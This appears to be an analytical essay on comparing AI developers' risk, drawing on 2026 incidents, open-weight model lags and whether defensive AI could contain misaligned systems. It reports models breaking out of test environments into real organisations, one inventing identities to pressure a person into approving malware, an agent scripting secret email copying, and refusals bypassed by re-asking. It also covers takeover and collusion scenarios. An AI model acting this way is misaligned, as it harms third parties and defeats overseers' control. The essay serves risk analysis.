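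OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July and published a detailed report in August. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those events.

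### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and by the next day had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating from April. The break-ins happened during tests involving Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had been told to break into fictional companies, and they mostly assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise.

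Meta's model also broke into another company's systems during an Irregular test. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed this to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's three break-ins happened in Irregular's tests too. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* also lists OpenAI among developers with incidents in tests Irregular oversaw, although the Hugging Face breach happened in OpenAI's internal testing. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure.

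This is an example of a common cause, so treating these as four independent signs of carelessness partly counts one contractor's mistake four times. The least careful organisation may be a contractor that several developers share, and the Future of Life Institute's index grades only developers. A shared fault can also be easy to remove. Lahav says Irregular solved the problem within a day, which would have protected all its clients at once.

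The contractor is only part of the explanation, however. Anthropic concedes that it could have checked for internet access before the tests or watched them more closely. CTech reports that when a critic said "it seems like they weren't even looking", Anthropic answered that it monitored tests in real time but had not set up the monitoring for this situation. If four developers relied on Irregular's isolation without checking it well enough, that was probably more an industry habit than one company's lapse.

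The models also behaved differently once they had reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The contractor's error let both models reach real systems, but their training may have affected what they did next. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

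### Why the best-rated developers had the break-ins

The four companies in the table also hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index. None of the other five companies in the index appears in the Associated Press timeline, which runs to late October. Incident counts don't measure risk, since they would rank xAI, which got an F in the index, as safer than Anthropic.

Part of the explanation is that a leading developer runs a great many tests of what its models can do, often with safeguards off, and each test is a chance for an incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents came from six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. A developer with the same rate of incidents that had run only 5,000 such tests would have had about a 90% chance of having no incidents.

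Capability matters too, but developers behind the frontier can also have incidents. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, which a much weaker model probably could not have done. Anthropic's models, however, got into systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Google's model guessed a password in one case. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

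These companies may also be less careful than their reputations suggest. Unmonitored tests and unchecked internet connections are ordinary lapses, and an index based largely on published policies would probably miss them. Both explanations seem partly right. A developer can be more careful with each test than its rivals and still cause more incidents, because it runs more tests with more capable models.

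### Who looks and who tells

Victims often failed to notice the break-ins. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that models under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of the victims had noticed, and the AI companies reported the cases voluntarily, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). The agency didn't name the companies, so these cases aren't evidence for or against any particular developer.

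If victims don't notice, the number of known incidents depends mostly on which developers search for them. Anthropic's break-ins went undetected for up to three months, until another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. A developer that has never searched may have no known incidents, just as Anthropic had none in June.

Developers also differ in how readily they disclose incidents. The Information reported Meta's case before Meta confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026), and Google disclosed its break-ins about four months after they happened, following questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI quickly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach but was slow to tell the Australian government that its agent had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. The blog post *Profitable Panic*, from AI Central, puts the delay at 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony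 Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. An OpenAI executive later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and accepted that the company should have spoken sooner, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

Incidents at Chinese developers may be even harder to learn about. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found a published safety result for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. Technical papers from Chinese companies describe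 agents cheating and trying to break out of tests, so the lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence that none has happened.

Public totals have the same weakness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above a previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Some of that rise may reflect increased attention after the Hugging Face breach. Totals can also include duplicates. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries that appear to describe the same Meta break-in, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026).

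*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. In September, OpenAI promised to investigate and report misaligned behaviour, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). If it keeps that promise, its count of reported incidents will rise even if its models behave no worse.

### Whether the failures were contained

Sceptics reply that these incidents did little harm. The AI Central post argues that each one looks minor on close inspection, and that news coverage ignores all the times AI systems work without trouble. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed their safeguards, and that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests. One could add that careful developers are the ones that found and published their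 failures.

Anthropic showed some care, though late, by publishing three break-ins that nobody else had noticed. Without its review, they might still be unknown. This applies less to the other companies. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and journalists pushed Meta and Google to move faster. Transluce, an independent research lab, also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website.

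The claim that the failures were contained is harder to accept, because the agents got out of the environments meant to hold them. The damage stayed small partly because most of the agents were only trying to pass a test, and partly because of other people's defences. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

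Misconfigured tests don't account for all of the behaviour either. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hindustan Times attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. Anthropic's October review of an incident during the institute's testing describes how Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a person into approving malware. The company found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved. Anthropic had called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but that description fits this one poorly.

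Some failures stopped early. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Near misses like this are valuable evidence, but a developer that reports them will appear to have more problems than one that doesn't report them.

### What it would take to estimate per-developer risk

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on four things:

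reported incidents = risky runs × incidents per run × share found × share published

In an invented example, the careless developer is eight times as dangerous per run and has twice as many incidents, but reports only one.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky runs | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share found | 90% | 20% |
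| Share of those published | 100% | 25% |
| Reported incidents | 9 | 1 |

Researchers cannot yet fill in this table for real companies. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. That number is less alarming than it sounds, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The British institute's count of 17 actions to two is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs each model had.

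Developers would also need a common definition of an incident. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test designed to provoke escape attempts, according to The Free Press Journal. That is about 350 times the share of runs that led to break-ins in Anthropic's July review, largely because the two figures count different things under different conditions.

The share of incidents that a company finds is the hardest figure to get, but an auditor could estimate it by searching the same records independently. Suppose the company finds 40 incidents and the auditor finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The company has found two-thirds of the auditor's cases. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 60, and ten are on neither list. The method underestimates the total if both searches miss the same kinds of misconduct.

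Investigators would also have to work out who was responsible. In October, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. It would be unfair to count this case against Google in the same way as a failure in its own tests.

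Even a complete count would measure only incidents. Nobody has a figure for how often an AI incident would lead to a catastrophe, comparable to Klotz's estimate of how often a laboratory escape would start a pandemic. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. The answers would be better evidence of the risk of catastrophe than the number of break-ins is.

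## Lagging developers and open-weight releases

A developer some months behind the leading companies can be just as dangerous as they are, even though most of the known AI incidents of 2026 happened at the leaders. If models at a certain level of capability can help people build a weapon, every developer that reaches that level creates the danger again. If the leader reaches it with strong safeguards and a follower reaches it six months later with weak ones, large-scale misuse becomes possible when the follower gets there.

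That follower isn't necessarily the least careful developer. An attacker needs only one capable model without effective safeguards, so the first developer to provide one matters most. DeepSeek and Mistral scored below the Chinese company Z.ai in the Future of Life Institute's index. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. A more careless developer with weaker models adds little to the risk of misuse until it catches up, and by then attackers may already have a model that is good enough.

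### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in just 5% of the samples that represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older model's, the average lag is six months.

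The real gap may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models by outside companies may exaggerate the difference. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a public benchmark of software repairs, but they scored 42% and 78% on a private software benchmark.

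The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leading model at the time. The four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes the best open-weight model rather than a typical one.

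Newer estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) used Epoch's index of hacking ability to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but they put the leading open models roughly three to seven months behind.

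A model can be further behind at the most dangerous level of capability than its average score suggests. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks based on real browser flaws. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 also took over the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

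A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent and the victim didn't notice the failures, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The attempts would also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long attack run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, while the closed models it used for comparison cost about $85.

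### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor requests, ban users or withdraw the model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

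This matters most when safeguards are the main thing preventing harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model would make those safeguards nearly useless against this danger.

A weaker open-weight model can create more risk than a stronger closed one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to use AI to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with an unprotected model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If a closed model's safeguards stop 99% of those who would have succeeded, the chance falls to 0.1%. An open-weight model that gives each person a tenth of the original chance of success would create a risk of 1%, ten times that of the closed model.

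Users can also make an open model more capable. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training more than doubled its scores on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Someone else with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains starting from GLM-5.2's published weights. Tests at release therefore can't show the most that a model will ever be able to do.

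### How well open-weight developers test for danger

Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking when it released GLM-5.2. CAISI tested all three. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

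Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. It published the model's hacking scores, gave selected security partners early access and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once released. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and hacking scores measure a model's capability, not how hard it is to misuse.

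Government institutes can do some of the safety work that developers leave undone. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, and the British and American institutes published their assessment four days before the planned release. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. This gave defenders a warning, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release.

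OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and reported that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. Such a test gives much better evidence about an open model than a count of refusals, but its value depends on the developer trying as hard as future attackers will.

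Mistral, the best-known open-weight developer in Europe, received an F for risk assessment, though it may do more testing than that grade reflects. But tests it keeps private don't help outsiders prepare for a model that anyone can download.

### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". She argued that society should use this time to prepare for the capability's spread, because trying to prevent the spread altogether is unlikely to work. Whether the time is long enough depends on how long defences take:

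months of exposure = months needed for defences − lag in months

There is no period of exposure if defences are ready before the open-weight model arrives. Suppose that in January a closed model with strong safeguards becomes able to break into ordinary company networks, and that companies need six months from then to protect themselves. An open-weight model that can do the same in April gives attackers three months before defences are ready in July, while one that arrives in August gives them no time at all.

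| Time needed for defences | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 12 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 36 months | 33 months | 29 months |

Small differences in the lag therefore matter most when defences take a few months to build, as they may for software. If defences take years, as they might for new vaccines or better ventilation against engineered diseases, even the longest current lag would leave people exposed for most of that time.

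Defences also improve gradually. If organisations fix a fifth of their remaining weaknesses each month, 51% of the original weaknesses are left after three months and 21% after seven. A longer lag would therefore reduce the damage but not prevent it entirely.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time well. In April, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post that summarizes a paper on the results. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology companies, but about 40% more than 26 large companies outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually well prepared.

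Users remain exposed to a software flaw until they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could remove much of this danger by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

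*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October that strained the specialists who respond to them. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, since disclosed flaws can be fixed, but the strain also suggests that defenders have little spare capacity if attacks increase.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while its predecessor had always failed. If an open-weight model matched Astra four to seven months after Astra's September release, attackers would have this ability between January and April 2027. But AISI does not assume that open models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability. The simulated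 network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier.

### Less computing power, and the benefits of openness

Followers usually have less computing power than the leaders, but this has not kept them far behind. Epoch AI's data include an estimate that DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about an eighth of the computing that Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 matched Claude's score on the Capabilities Index three months after Claude's release. A follower can save computing by using methods that others have already shown to work.

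It may also save effort by training on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models, a claim that Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports as unproven. If distillation is important, a leading company could lengthen the lag by limiting access to its best models, and a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too. This would weaken the argument that a careful company's restraint simply lets careless ones catch up.

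Limited computing power is even less of an obstacle to using a model than to training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. At that point, an attacker no longer needs to rent computing power from a company that might notice the attack.

Open models also help defenders. AISI uses published weights for safety research that would be impossible without them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because American models' guardrails had blocked its requests. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated,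 because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt.

Both men have a point, and which effect is larger probably depends on the capability. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to fix them, but a model that helps people design a pathogen doesn't let defenders produce a vaccine as quickly. Defenders could also get many of the benefits through early access, as Anthropic's 13 partners did. Early access works less well for small organisations that a company is unlikely to choose, and for those whose legitimate requests look like attacks.

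Openness could in principle also make the leading developers less reckless. In Gan's model, companies stop racing if they all publish their capability findings at once, but releasing a finished model's weights months later reveals much less.

### Misuse and loss of control

There is less reason to worry about followers when the danger is an AI escaping human control. A follower mostly builds systems at a level of capability that another developer has already reached without a catastrophe, which is some reassurance if the two use similar methods. The leader has no such reassurance when it trains a model more capable than any before it.

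In Gan's baseline scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month takeoff period. A follower four months behind on the same path therefore still has at least three-quarters of its own danger ahead when the leader finishes. The follower adds little to the total risk before that point but could add a great deal afterwards, unless the leader's AI can protect everyone or the follower stops.

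The follower also has more time to make its systems safe. In the same scenario, four extra months of safety research lower the danger at each level of capability by about 29%. A follower that ignored published safety work would not get this benefit.

Open weights make loss of control harder to rule out at capability levels that seemed safe for the leading developer. A closed model may have caused no catastrophe partly because its developer monitored it and limited what it could do. People who download an equally capable open-weight model can remove such limits, train it to pursue different aims and run many copies without supervision. The leader's experience is weaker evidence that the open-weight model is safe, because the leader never ran its own model that way.

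## Whether careful developers' AI can contain a misaligned system

A failed or misaligned system built by a careless developer need not cause a catastrophe if someone else's AI can contain it, meaning stop it in time. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also protect people from criminals, hostile states and companies that used AI to seize power. With such defences, even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival.

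Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers every runner. He hopes that careful companies and governments will always have enough combined power to keep careless ones from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from doing catastrophic harm. He thinks the careful ones may need powerful AI of their own to do this. If they gave up AI altogether, careless developers would probably end up with the strongest systems.

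Defenders would have several advantages over an escaped system. They can use their computing power openly, while the system has to find computers to run on and avoid attention. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay about defensive AI, adds that defenders may have public trust, help from the authorities, and legal access to money and staff. But the escaped system can break the law by spreading to hacked servers or hiring people with stolen money, and it can manipulate others into helping it.

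### What defenders would have to do

Containment has four steps.

| Step | What defenders need | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring across many networks, including those of careless developers | The system behaves normally until it is ready to act |
| Attribute | Records that link an attack to a particular AI | Investigators blame criminals or a hostile country |
| Respond | The means and authority to cut the system off | Copies are running in several countries |
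| Recover | Clean backups and a way to run essential services meanwhile | A hidden copy starts again |

The essay on defensive AI illustrates these requirements with an invented system called LogiCore-7, which passes its developer's alignment tests and then hides copies of itself in connected networks. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the system is using more computing power than its job requires. Staff at an emergency centre connect the two alerts, isolate the servers, fix the flaws and shut the system down. The story makes the requirements clear, but because it is fictional, it is not evidence that containment would work.

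Detection may be harder than the story suggests. If defenders monitored a million AI agents and only one was trying to spread, a detector that wrongly flagged one normal agent in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Defenders also can't rely on developers to notice first, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Failure at any one of the four steps can defeat containment. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, defenders would contain only 41% of misaligned systems. To contain three-quarters, they would need each step to work 93% of the time. Separate layers of defence can make up for this. Two layers that each stop half of misaligned systems would together stop three-quarters, if they fail independently.

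### Containment in the five-developer example

In the running example of four careful developers and one careless one, the total risk is 23.2% if failures are independent. If defenders stop a share k of failures, each developer's risk falls from p to (1 − k)p:

P = 1 − [1 − (1 − k)p₁][1 − (1 − k)p₂]…[1 − (1 − k)pₙ]

If defenders contain three-quarters of failures (k = 0.75), the total risk falls to about 6%. If they contain only 41%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the careless developer accounts for most of the remaining risk, because containment of this kind reduces every developer's risk by the same proportion.

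Defenders might instead have a method that works against every misaligned system or against none. If it has a 75% chance of working, the total risk over one period is almost the same, but the results diverge over time.

| Defence | Risk over one period | Risk over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 93% |
| Stops each failure with a 75% chance, independently | 5.9% | 46% |
| 75% chance of stopping every failure, otherwise stops none | 5.8% | 23% |

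The all-or-nothing defence has the lower average risk over ten periods because a method that works will keep working. But if it doesn't work, people face the full 93% risk, and they may have taken fewer precautions because they trusted it.

Containment helps much less if it fails for the same reason that the developers do. In the earlier example with a common cause, the total risk is 7.9%, which includes a 4% chance that alignment is too hard for everyone's methods. In that case, the defenders' AI would be misaligned too. If containment stops three-quarters of the other failures but none of these shared ones, the total falls only to 5%. If it also stopped three-quarters of the shared failures, the total would fall to 2%.

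### Prevention or defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, thinks it would be too late to defend against a dangerous system once it exists. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the proteins without knowing what they are for. The proteins form microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once, leaving defenders almost nothing to respond to beforehand.

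Yudkowsky concludes that a careful leader must prevent others from building such systems, because he expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. This would require a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop them all. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the leader's AI would have to be. He argues that any AI capable of something comparable would be extremely dangerous if misaligned.

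This argument is strongest if an attack can succeed without any warning. The evidence that one can is mostly thought experiments, but the lack of past cases offers little reassurance about systems nobody has built. The argument is weaker if governments can stop dangerous projects by ordinary means, since inspectors can close a data centre without superhuman AI. *The Problem*, a later statement from Yudkowsky's institute, favours this kind of measure and says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert a catastrophe.

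Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks the defenders' chances depend heavily on how freely their AI can act. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he is strongly pessimistic about whether people with obedient AI helpers could defend themselves against an autonomous AI that ruthlessly sought power. He is less pessimistic if the defenders' AI can invent technology, copy itself and improve itself without waiting for people. But he expects people would then lose control of the future within years, and the outcome would depend entirely on whether those AIs had good values.

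Byrnes also criticizes the inconsistency of saying that defensive AI will be safe because humans will supervise it closely, and later saying that it will be effective because it thinks and acts at machine speed. If supervisors need an hour to approve each countermeasure, an attacker that changes its methods every minute can change them 60 times before the defenders respond. Supervisors could approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting a server, but a capable attacker would try to create situations the supervisors had not foreseen.

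Karnofsky is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he doesn't rely on one decisive act. Careful developers could share safety methods, protect their models from theft, expose dangers and help governments monitor risky projects. If safe AI were in wide use, a misaligned system would also find fewer security holes and have more trouble making money or gaining allies. But he thinks success would be hard even if making an AI safe took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

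### Whether the defenders are ahead

The better-rated developers are currently ahead, which helps if the danger comes from a careless developer behind them. Their lead helps much less if the leader loses control of a new model, because everyone else would then have to contain a system more capable than their own. If defenders stopped three-quarters of the careless developer's failures but none of the careful developers', the total risk in the example would be 8.7% instead of 5.9%.

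Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defenders may not need the best AI. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could by then equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters to protect against disease.

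Experts disagree about how much advantage a lead in AI gives. In a survey of their views, Miotti describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily overcome its opponents' defences. If this is right, a misaligned leader could defeat everyone as easily as a careful one could protect them. Buterin's hope requires the leader's advantage to be small enough that a second-best defence still works.

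### Whether the defenders' AI is trustworthy

Containment also depends on the careful developers' AI being aligned. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Machines of faithful obedience* considers it plausible that very capable systems will pass a developer's checks while having misaligned long-term aims, and also that companies in a race will deploy systems they have already caught trying to escape or sabotage research. A misaligned defensive system would be especially dangerous because defenders would have given it access to their networks and authority to act.

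The five-developer example gives a rough limit on how much of this danger is acceptable. If the defence lowers the total risk from 23.2% to 5.9%, using it makes the world safer only if the defensive AI has less than an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the same defence would lower the risk from 4% to 1%, the limit is 3%. Defenders who face a greater danger can therefore justify using a less tested defence. Karnofsky warns that defenders could easily be biased towards thinking their own systems are safer.

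Even if no single AI can defeat humanity, several might cooperate to do it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be able to examine one another's code and make agreements that people couldn't join or check. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another inspects the designs for danger. The inspector approves a dangerous design because the designer has committed to sharing the universe with the inspector. If he is right, using one AI to watch another would provide little protection.

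*Vitalik's response to AI 2027* raises the same worry about Buterin's plan, objecting that the best AIs, if allied, could refuse to produce the defensive technology or make it badly. It argues that the plan needs more independent AIs than the scenario contains.

Collusion is mainly a danger if the defenders' AI is misaligned, because an aligned system would have no reason to accept a deal that harmed people. Yudkowsky also says that human-level AIs can't make these code-based agreements, so defenders may be able to use such systems against each other for a time. Defenders could reduce the risk further by choosing systems from different developers and restricting communication between them. OpenAI's test agents got around similar restrictions in July, although those agents shared a developer and a task.

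### Attack and defence in computer security

Better AI helps attackers as well as defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws to study the effect of both sides investing more. In both models, more investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

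A small calculation shows how this can happen with software. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker succeeds only by finding one the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

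When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker mostly benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Eventually the defender fixes nearly all of them and the attacker has little left to use. The defender also benefits from being ahead in the search. If it finds 95% of the flaws and the attacker finds only half, the attacker's chance of success is 22%.

Real software falls short of this because users install fixes late and programmers keep adding new flaws. In the last row, if users have installed only 80% of the available fixes, the attacker's chance rises from 9% to 90%. Early access to Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have helped companies find flaws, but Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence from AI companies that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks.

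Attackers can also choose their target. The essay on defensive AI argues that defenders lose if an attacker can win in any one area that is sufficient for a takeover, even if they succeed elsewhere. If there were five such areas and an attacker tried them all, defenders would need a 94% chance of holding each to have a 75% chance of holding all five. Defence against a takeover would then be close to a weakest-link good.

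Defenders can stop a takeover by blocking any one of the steps it requires. A system that breaks into a bank still needs computers, electricity and people or robots to act for it. If a takeover takes four steps and defenders have an independent 50% chance of stopping each, they have a 94% chance of stopping any single attempt. Containment in computer security is therefore most plausible against systems that need many steps and some time to become dangerous.

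### Engineered pathogens

Biology is less favourable to defenders, because they cannot send people a fix the way they update software. The essay on defensive AI rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present, though it calls its ratings speculative. A misaligned system could arrange the release of a pathogen in many cities before the first patients looked unusual, and shutting the system down afterwards would not stop the disease.

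The filters and lamps that Buterin proposes can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified, so they don't depend on detecting or attributing the attack. If each infected person would normally infect three others, defences have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections for the outbreak to shrink. Suppose that 80% of infections happen indoors and the equipment prevents 80% of those. It would prevent 64% of all infections, which is nearly enough, and isolating some patients could make up the difference.

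Such equipment would have to be in most buildings before an attack. Buterin assumes that AI will have transformed industry by then, but an attacker may need only a small laboratory and could be ready long before defenders had equipped the world's buildings. Filters would make some attacks much less deadly, but the attacker could instead choose a disease that spreads by touch or one that attacks crops.

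Stopping a biological attack before release is probably more promising. An AI without its own laboratory needs people or companies to supply and assemble biological material. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which doesn't require advanced AI. This protection depends on nearly all suppliers screening, because an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

### Whether defenders may act in time

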